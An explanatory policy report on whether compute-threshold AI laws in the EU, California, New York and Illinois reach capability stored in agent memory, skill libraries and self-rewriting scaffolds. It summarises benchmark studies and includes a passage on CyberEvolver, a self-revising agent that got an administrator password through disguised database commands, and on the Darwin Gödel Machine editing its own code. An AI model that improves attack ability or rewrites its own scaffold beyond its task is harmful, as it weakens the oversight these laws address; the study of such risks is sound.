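# AI laws that regulate models, and capability stored in memory, tools and skills

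## The parts of an AI system and the idea of a regulated model

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) mostly regulate models, which they identify by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same figure. But the products that people use contain more than a model. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, may keep notes from earlier jobs, a library of instructions and software tools, and with these the same model can do work that it could not do alone. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that existing rules treat the trained model as the thing to regulate while capability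 moves into the software around it. Whether a law covers that capability depends on exactly what the law regulates, and therefore on how the parts of such a product fit together.

### Weights, training and inference

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large collection of numbers arranged in a certain structure, called the architecture. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how an input becomes an output. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. Software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

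Training sets the weights. The computer runs text through the model (the forward pass), compares the predicted token with the real one, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights slightly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) distinguishes two stages of training at companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where he is chief science officer. Both stages change the weights. Pretraining produces a raw model that can predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

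Inference means running the finished model. It uses only forward passes and doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends. To use information from that conversation later, other software has to store it and put it back into the model's input.

### One request through a deployed agent

That other software is the scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, and a loop in which to act. Suppose a clerk at a shipping firm asks an agent to fill in a PDF customs form for a shipment much like last month's. In this example, skills work as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes, which also uses PDF forms as its example. The details of memory vary by product.

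1. The scaffold builds the input. It joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to the clerk's message and adds the name and description of every installed skill.
2. It searches the memory store, a collection of text saved from earlier work, and adds whatever resembles the request. Here that might be a note that this port rejects forms without a tariff code.
3. The model runs on this input and its output is a command to open the PDF skill. A skill is a saved set of instructions or code for one kind of task; in Anthropic's format it is a folder with a main instruction file and, often, further files and scripts. The scaffold opens the main file and appends its text to the input. If that text points to a second file about filling in forms, the model can call for that one as well.
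4. The model calls a tool. Anthropic's PDF skill includes a short program that extracts all the fields from a form. It runs like any other program, and neither its code nor the PDF has to pass through the model.
5. Once the form is complete, the agent saves something new: a line in the memory store, or a fresh skill with the steps that worked and a script for this port's odd layout.

The weights are the same at the end as at the beginning. But the next clerk with the same problem may get a correct form on the first attempt, because the input now includes lessons from the earlier job.

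Ability can accumulate in this way in the memory store, the skill library, the collection of tools, and the scaffold's own code where the agent has permission to edit it. This report calls any of these an "external store". External stores can hold knowledge and also programs that do work for the model. Anthropic notes that sorting a list by generating it token by token takes far more computation than running a sorting program. It describes the amount of material a skill can hold as "effectively unbounded" because the agent opens a file only when a task calls for it. The company advises users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and says it also aims for agents to create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

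A store is also easy to separate from the model. In December 2025 Anthropic published its skill format as an open standard so that skills can move between platforms. A firm can replace the model and keep its skill library, or copy the library to many customers without copying the model's weights.

Continual training is a different process, although it may look the same from outside. The developer keeps adjusting the weights after release, which produces a new set of weights. A company might also collect its agent's notes and transcripts and train its next model on them. Under its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) would then count the computation used to generate that text as part of the training compute, provided the text is not publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the computation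 for all 100. If the scaffold only pastes the same text from a file into the model's input, the text adds nothing to the computation used for weight updates.

### Where the model ends

Engineers and lawyers have no settled rule for where a model ends and a system begins. Heim and Koessler noted the lack of a rule in 2024 and asked regulators to provide one. For their own purposes, they counted weights and source code as the model and everything beyond as the system. The fullest treatment since then is *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), who screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", with some double counting in both figures. Many texts describe a model only as a part of a system, or define a subtype such as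 "general-purpose AI model" without defining "model" itself. This omission matters more in a statute that places duties on whoever provides the model than in a policy paper.

Sun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose definitions the EU and standards bodies adapted. In 2019 the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of the outside world that a system draws on to act. By 2024 it described a model as the core component that turns inputs into outputs, with parameters that usually remain fixed after deployment. Sun and colleagues start from the later wording and define a model, for present-day neural networks, as trained parameters together with their architecture. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these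 with any other components.

Under this test, an element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights qualify, and so does an adapter, which is a small set of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches to a frozen model. A system prompt does not qualify, nor does a database from which the scaffold retrieves text. A safety filter may qualify if it is itself a trained network, but not if it is a list of rules. Sun and colleagues do not classify skills, but a skill is a folder of instructions and scripts with no trained parameters, so it must fall outside the model. They class an agent that combines a model, a memory store and tools as a system.

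This boundary has mattered in real disputes. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene materials. It faulted the system rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the output. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral back end, separate from its database of face data. Sun and colleagues caution that Clearview's outcomes in different countries depended more on differences in privacy law than on definitions. Still, any company that keeps capability in a database alongside a model could make a similar argument.

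One objection to this narrow definition is that companies do not sell weights alone. The "model" a customer buys usually includes filters and a system prompt, and Anthropic switched from publishing a "Model Card" to a "System Card" with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues reply that packaging a model with other components does not change the model itself. Where the technical meaning is too narrow for a law's purpose, they advise legislators to expand the law's scope explicitly rather than redefine the term. Under that approach, a legislature that wants to cover skill libraries would have to say so in the law.

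It can also attach its duties to something other than a model. Five units of regulation recur in the laws and proposals:

- A model: the weights and the architecture that puts them to use.
- A system: one or more models with the interface, configuration and other components around them.
- An agent: a system that selects and takes actions over several steps towards a goal.
- A service: what a provider offers to users, whatever technology lies behind it.
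- A company: the developer as an organisation, with all its models and internal practices.

### Why lawmakers count training compute

A law that regulates models needs a trigger, a fact that determines which models it covers. The usual trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This differs from computing speed, the number of operations performed per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, which adds up to 1.9×10^20 operations over a week.

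Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, show how to estimate the total from two numbers. In the forward pass each parameter enters roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations for each token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4P. Over D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

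C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for these models P counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10^25, compared with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation.

The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission accepts either method, so long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement.

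The formula explains much of why compute thresholds appeal to legislators. A developer knows P and D from its plans, so it can tell before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold, and a regulator can impose duties on the training itself. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that the count costs little to make and that outsiders can check it, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's design or data. A threshold also spares small firms, since the cost of training rises with the count. They put the computing bill at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic 2024 rental prices. The threshold is also hard to evade, because for a given architecture and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model.

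Using training compute to decide which models to regulate depends on compute tracking what lawmakers care about. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in three steps: more compute goes with better prediction of text, better prediction with more capability, and more capability with more risk. None of these links is tight. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to choose which models to test. They would also leave fine-tuning, the later and smaller rounds of training, out of the count because it usually came to around 1% of pretraining compute, whereas the EU Act's recitals include it.

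The condition "for a given architecture and training method" is the weak point for external stores, because a skill library changes neither. Erben and colleagues do not count gains from techniques that leave the parameters unchanged. They also name two developments that could undermine compute thresholds. First, companies might keep reusing one base model and improve it after pretraining with methods that need little compute. This would make the threshold useless as a preventive tool, though Erben and colleagues saw no evidence of it in 2025. Second, training efficiency might improve faster than training runs grow.

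There is now direct evidence on the second point. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December 2026 and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers.

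### Two companies

Two invented companies make the laws easier to compare, and later sections put each law to both of them.

Case A is a developer. Its largest model has 300 billion active parameters and went through 20 trillion tokens of training, so its training compute is

6 × (3×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 operations.

That much training would take about twelve weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. The count is above the European threshold of 10^25 operations and below the American threshold of 10^26, and a 30% error in either direction would not move it across either one. The company has not trained a larger model. Given Anthropic's disclosure, a model of this size isn't necessarily second-rate. The company sells the model with an agent that writes and keeps its own skills, and the skill library grows with every customer's jobs.

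Case B is a start-up that runs a memory and skill service on another company's frontier model. That model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the start-up pays to use it over the internet. The start-up saves what worked for its customers, turns it into skills, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a similar task comes in. It holds no weights and trains no model, so its training compute stays at zero however large its skill library grows. The model's developer did all the training and may never have seen any of the skills.

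## How much capability memory, skills and scaffolds add

Legislators have reason to care about a skill library like Case B's only if it makes an agent much more capable. Researchers test this by keeping a model's weights fixed and comparing its success rates on the same tasks with and without a store. The average change in success rate over a set of tasks ranges from a gain of forty percentage points to a loss of more than eleven.

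### Gains measured in training compute

A percentage point on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) isn't worth the same as a point on another, and neither converts directly into the operations that laws count. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a technique applied after training. In principle the calculation has four steps:

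1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would bring a model without the technique up to the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The method assumes developers spent training compute as efficiently as possible, because a badly trained model would make the technique look better than it is.

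The third step is the hard one, and Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments. They looked for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that did not, then took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20-fold. For a model that retrieves similar text from a database, the lower bound was 43-fold on one dataset and less on others. For an agent with a memory and a chance to learn from its mistakes, it was above 10-fold on a coding test, though the agent used about 80 times the usual inference compute. Most of the techniques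 they surveyed had estimated gains above 5-fold.

For comparison, Case A's model would need only 2.8 times its training compute to reach 10^26 operations. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not equivalent to five times the training, because more training improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator improves only its arithmetic. They also had little confidence in any single estimate.

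Their figures are out of date, because the techniques are from 2023 or earlier and developers have since trained some of them, above all step-by-step reasoning, into the models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the same measure and reports a gain of about ten for early reasoning models on three tests of mathematics and science. That gain is in the weights, so it is little evidence of what external stores add. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements after pretraining add a factor of about three each year, but the estimate covers synthetic training data as well as scaffolds. The newer experiments on memory, skills and scaffolds mostly report success rates, without converting them into training compute.

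### Memory that the model writes

The simplest store is text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a "playbook" of short entries, which the scaffold puts into the model's input. The same model fills three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons. The Curator writes those lessons up as new entries, and ordinary software adds them to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

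The last step addresses a problem with an earlier method, which had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. In the next rewrite, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the playbook on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps such as email and payments. They used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three roles so that no gain could come from a stronger model's knowledge. The agent averaged 42.4% without a playbook and 59.4% with one built from practice tasks and their correct answers. It averaged 57.2% when the only feedback came from the environment, such as whether its code ran. A competing method that optimises a single prompt averaged 46.4%.

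The feedback was essential. An agent labelling terms in financial filings gets no error message when it makes a mistake. On that task, the model updated its playbook as it worked, and its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers but fell to 67.3% without them.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds an agent's memory without using any correct answers. The memory starts empty. For each new task, the software searches it for similar past cases and adds the matching entries to the agent's instructions. After the attempt, a model judges whether it succeeded, and the agent records a strategy from a success or a warning from a failure. The model's judgments were right only 72.7% of the time in one check, but the method still worked.

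On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, this memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7% without memory, so on this test adding memory to Flash helped slightly more than switching to Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, the memory raised Flash from 34.2% to 38.8%, still well below the 54.0% that Pro scored without it.

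Memory also made extra inference compute more useful. Ouyang and colleagues had the agent try each shopping task five times and submit its best attempt. This raised the success rate from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory, and from 49.7% to 55.1% with ReasoningBank.

Other studies have found much smaller gains. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), the memory stores grew substantially, but the agent gained 4.6 points with free-form notes and 2.8 points with a memory that also held code. It gained 24.4 points when the experimenters supplied the structure of each character, so it could use good material but had produced little of it from experience. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, covers several controlled tests in which purpose-built memory did no better than leaving recent history in the input. In one of them, a model kept consolidating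 its notes, and its performance first rose and then fell below the level without memory. A large store built up over a long time can therefore make an agent worse, which is a problem for any rule that would treat a store's size as a sign of capability.

Some reported gains may also come from something other than the memory. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) changed one component at a time in systems that answer questions about long chat histories. Swapping only the embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are, changed accuracy by 6.2 points. Mem0, a memory product, scored 11 points higher than plain text search when the search used one embedding model and 1.2 points lower when it used another. An agent that managed its own memory scored 42%, while basic retrieval scored 47%. These tests measure recall, so they don't show whether an agent improves with practice, but they are a reason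 to distrust small gains from complicated designs.

### Skill libraries

The idea of a skill library goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote so that it could reuse them. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, compared with about 37,000 in a snapshot from January 2026.

They also ran the most thorough test of whether skills work. Their benchmark has 87 professional tasks, from flood forecasting to financial filings, and a program checks each result. They ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold three times on every task, with and without skills from human experts. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

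In the flood task, agents had to use US government data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the distribution US government hydrologists use and the exact software calls. Across subjects, gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, where models presumably need less instruction. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more, and the longest skill documents added almost nothing.

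The average of 16.6 points was measured under favourable conditions. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality, whereas real libraries are less carefully selected. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks under progressively harder conditions, in which agents first had to choose which skills to load and later had to search for them in a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even when the right skills were still available.

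Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In this part of the SkillsBench study, one session read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. The pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own company's scaffold. Li and colleagues examined twelve of the runs. In ten, the second session never opened the skills. In some others, writing the skills took effort away from the task. When the agent did use its own skill, it could repeat a mistake that the skill stated as fact. One skill for measuring a scanned object wrongly gave the coordinates in millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. *SoK* (2026) reports a smaller loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, but *Evolve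 Where It Matters* (2026) cautions that the tasks changed between versions, so the two figures don't show a trend.

This experiment doesn't show that Case A's self-written library is harmless. The agent in the experiment wrote its skills before it had done any work, with no feedback on whether they were right, while Case A's agent writes them after finishing real jobs. Experiments closer to Case A's arrangement give better results. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes Recuris, a system that builds a package of skills from an agent's experience. The package improved the model that produced it by 23.3 points.

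Such gains tend to be limited to tasks similar to those that produced them. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for PDF files that evolved in one professional role improved scores in that role but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) also reports larger gains on tasks like those the memory came from, and a slight loss on easy tasks that the agent already solved every time. A library built from customs forms would probably improve an agent's work on customs forms but help little with other tasks.

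### Scaffolds that rewrite their own code

A coding agent can edit programs, including its own scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (a different team from the one behind the playbook), built a system around this loop. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system does the following:

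1. It picks an agent from an archive of all earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the system return to an old version when a promising line goes bad. The weights never change.

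After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. With a different model, o3-mini, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages. The changes were mundane. The agent learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues used only the first version of the agent to do the editing, progress tapered off early, which suggests the improved agents were better at improving themselves. The process was slow, with one run taking about two weeks.

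The thirty-point gain is partly due to the baseline. The first agent was deliberately bare, and the best one it led to only equalled good open-source scaffolds written by hand, so much of the gain was catching up with existing work. Later systems go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, could not edit its rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

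Simple scaffolds can do about as well as more elaborate systems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published results on coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines, and 77.6% with the far richer OpenHands. *Harness Engineering* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) describes a system that started with a similarly small program, evolved it automatically and scored 71.9% on SWE-benchVerified. Within that system, long-term memory accounted for 5.6 points and tools for 3.3, while the evolved system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. The hand-written mini-SWE-agent did at least as well as the evolved system, though the published scores don't hold everything else equal.

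### Moving a store to another model

A store usually works with models other than the one that produced it, which makes it harder for a regulator to treat the two as one product. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified from 19.0% to 59.5%. It raised o3-mini's score less, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

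Memories also transfer between models, in both directions. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large went from 6.4% to 28.9% when given the memory of Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model. With its own memory, it reached 17.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 31.4% when given Mistral's memory. Mistral had solved seven tasks that Claude never did, so its notes contained something new, while Claude had solved 49 that Mistral never did. In each direction, the receiving model learned to do a little under a third of these tasks, so the two transfers differed mainly in how many new tasks there were to learn.

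A store can also help models that were released after it was built, or that its makers never used. The Recuris package, made with a mid-sized model, added 15.6 points to Claude Opus 5's score on simulated customer service for a shop, but three other models showed no measurable gain on the same test. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* found that skills drawn from several models' experience reached 73.1%, against 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from any single model. That would favour a company like Case B if it collected experience from many models, since each developer mostly sees experience from its own.

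Memories are less useful when they are transferred to a different model. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents benefited from other models' memories but did best with their own. One reason is that a model's notes contain only what it thought to record, and the rest of its capability stays in its weights. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gave notes written by GPT-6-Astra to other models, which then controlled a robot more successfully. But GPT-6-Astra had never written down that it closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, because it always did so, and models without that habit did not learn it from the notes.

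### Whether better models need the help less

The gains from memory, skills and scaffolds might shrink as models improve, because a better model should already know more of what a skill would tell it. Coding scaffolds show this pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Part of the narrowing may be because the second comparison covers fewer scaffolds and because scores near the top of a test have less room to differ.

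The results for memory and skills are less consistent. The table gives success rates in per cent. The AppWorld rows cover only the easier half of that benchmark, because it is the only half on which both models were tested.

| Study and test | Model | Without store | With store | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AppWorld, playbook built beforehand | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.3 | 70.3 | 17.0 |
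| Same test | GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 | 6.0 |
| AppWorld, playbook updated during the test | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.3 | 61.6 | 8.3 |
| Same test | GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 65.8 | 11.6 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 8.3 |
| Same test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 7.2 |
| Li and colleagues, SkillsBench in OpenHands | GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 |
| Same test | GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |

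How much a model gains seems to depend less on its general strength than on whether the task still contains something it doesn't know. GPT-5.1 gained much less than DeepSeek-V3.1 from a playbook built beforehand, but more than DeepSeek-V3.1 from one that it updated as it worked. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 was the strongest model without skills, and it gained more from them than its smaller relative did. For Claude models, however, the gain fell from 11.1 points with Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8. The Recuris package added 15.6 points to Claude Opus 5's score in the shop, but only one point on airline customer service, where the model already scored close to 90% without it.

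A cheap model with a good store can overtake a better model without one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. All the scaffolds raised its score substantially, and some raised it above that of GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues derived their lower bounds from this kind of comparison, and anyone who knew the training compute of both models could derive one here.

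A theoretical argument suggests that some of the benefit will last. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to reproduce, without a scaffold, what a model does with one. Models of the same size fell short, but larger models, or models allowed to reason at greater length, narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. The proposed explanation is that a scaffold can run a search of many steps, whereas a model that answers after little reasoning can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence. The proof assumes that some problems solvable by a search with very little memory (the class NL) can't be solved by circuits of fixed depth (the class TC⁰). Developers can evidently train the next model to do what a scaffold does, but they may need a bigger model or more inference.

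Average scores can also hide what a scaffold contributes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task with at least one scaffold, but no single scaffold was enough for all the tasks. Two scaffolds with similar scores may therefore give the same model different abilities, and a safety test that uses only one could miss some of the abilities the model has with the other.

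### Hazardous abilities

Frontier AI laws are concerned with catastrophic harm, so evidence about dangerous abilities matters more here than scores at online shopping. The clearest such evidence comes from hacking. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that revises itself after failed attacks. The researchers tested it on three cybersecurity benchmarks with four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared it with the original agent making up to 16 attempts, so that extra attempts alone could not explain a difference. Going from four attempts to 16 improved the original agent's results by only 1.4%. The self-revising agent did 13.6% better on average than the original did with 16 attempts.

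One challenge was to extract an administrator's password from a website's database by sending it disguised commands. Only 4.1% of 1,096 teams had solved it in competition. The original agent used its whole budget on an approach that failed, but its third-generation descendant got the password in 18 steps.

SkillsBench provides similar evidence on a much smaller scale. Expert skills raised the success rate on its seven cybersecurity tasks from 29.5% to 48.4%, although several of these tasks are defensive, such as detecting an intrusion. Its biology tasks cover only routine laboratory analysis, so they don't measure help with a pathogen. The Darwin Gödel Machine is relevant to autonomy because it improves its own code without human help. It ran in a sandbox and was tested on ordinary programming, and the paper reports no sign of harmful behaviour. None of these experiments tested a library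 like Case A's on dangerous tasks after months of customers' work.

General results, such as skills adding 29 points in natural science and 10 in mathematics, don't show how much skills would add to a plan for making a toxin. The gain could be large, because skills help most with specialised procedures, or small, because the agent would get little reliable feedback on whether its notes were right, and memory without feedback did badly in the finance tests. A developer can't determine the gain before release either, because most of the store doesn't exist yet. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would start at a capability level somewhat below the one known to be dangerous. To decide how wide the buffer should be, someone would have to repeat the dangerous-capability tests with the store attached, and keep repeating them as the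 store grows.

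## The definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by training compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A skill library can therefore affect whether their laws cover a model only if the computation that produced the library counts towards that threshold.

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The online archive AGORA has a copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025). New York passed a different law in 2025 but replaced it in March 2026 with a text close to California's, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor of Illinois signed the third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July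 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some of the Illinois duties, including yearly independent audits, start only in 2028.

### The clauses of the definition

The three laws define a frontier model in almost identical words. It must be a foundation model, meaning an AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Case A's model meets all three conditions. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would presumably fail the last two, however much computation its training took. Adaptability is a yes-or-no condition, so the number of tasks a company has already adapted its model to does not affect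 whether the model meets it.

Training the foundation model must also have taken a "quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. The laws count operations, so it makes no difference how fast the training ran. "Computing power" does sound like a speed, however, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes the same figure in an earlier bill as operations per second. Integer operations count as well, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching from floating-point to an integer format.

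Only training compute can bring a model under the definition. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations stays outside it even if it does very well on tests of dangerous abilities. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections may be too high if models below the threshold keep advancing the frontier, as Anthropic says some of its 2026 models did.

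The last clause determines what goes into the total. Developers must start with the computation used in the first training run and add whatever they later spend on "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" of an earlier foundation model. The count is therefore cumulative. Case A's company has used 3.6×10^25 operations and can use another 6.4×10^25 before it reaches the threshold. If it kept training the model on records of customers' jobs, at about six operations per parameter for each token, it would reach the threshold after

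(6.4×10^25) ÷ (6 × 3×10^11) ≈ 3.6×10^13 tokens,

or about 36 trillion. Spreading this training over several years and many small updates would not help, because each update adds to the same total.

The clause doesn't mention computation used to generate training data. The European Commission's guidelines count it if the data are not publicly accessible, but a developer in California would have to decide whether generating millions of practice problems is part of a "training run". Whether improvements kept outside the weights count is also unclear, because it depends on the phrase "other material modifications", which none of the three laws defines.

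### Whether a skill library is a material modification

On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only changes to the weights. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind as the items before it, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change weights. The clause also only explains how to calculate the computation with which a model "was trained", and no training takes place when an agent writes a skill file without changing any parameters. The phrase would still have a purpose on this reading, because developers can change weights in other ways, such as by merging two models.

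Other provisions support the narrow reading. The definition of "deploy" includes making a frontier model available for "combination with other software". The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Both provisions treat the model as separate from the software around it. If scaffolds and skills were part of the model, it would be hard to say what "other software" meant.

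The broad reading starts from the definition of an AI model, which in California and New York is an "engineered or machine-based system" that can be more or less autonomous and works out from its input what outputs to produce. An agent with tools and a skill library fits this description better than a file of weights, which does nothing until software runs it and whose autonomy depends largely on the scaffold. If the model is a system, anything that changes the system's abilities could be a material modification. Agents almost always failed without the flood-forecasting skill in SkillsBench, so adding that skill would surely be material.

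The wording elsewhere in the statutes also gives the broad reading some support. All three laws define "model weight" and use the term where they mean weights, as in the duty to describe how a developer protects unreleased weights from theft. But the clause on computation refers to modifications of a "foundation model" and does not mention weights.

Reinforcement learning provides a further argument for counting the compute an agent uses to write its own notes. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights. Generating the attempts is inference, but it would be odd to exclude it from a compute total that expressly includes reinforcement learning. An agent that attempts tasks, judges the results and writes down what it learned goes through nearly the same process, except that it changes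 a file instead of the weights. Anyone who takes the word "trained" seriously will think this difference means the agent's compute doesn't count.

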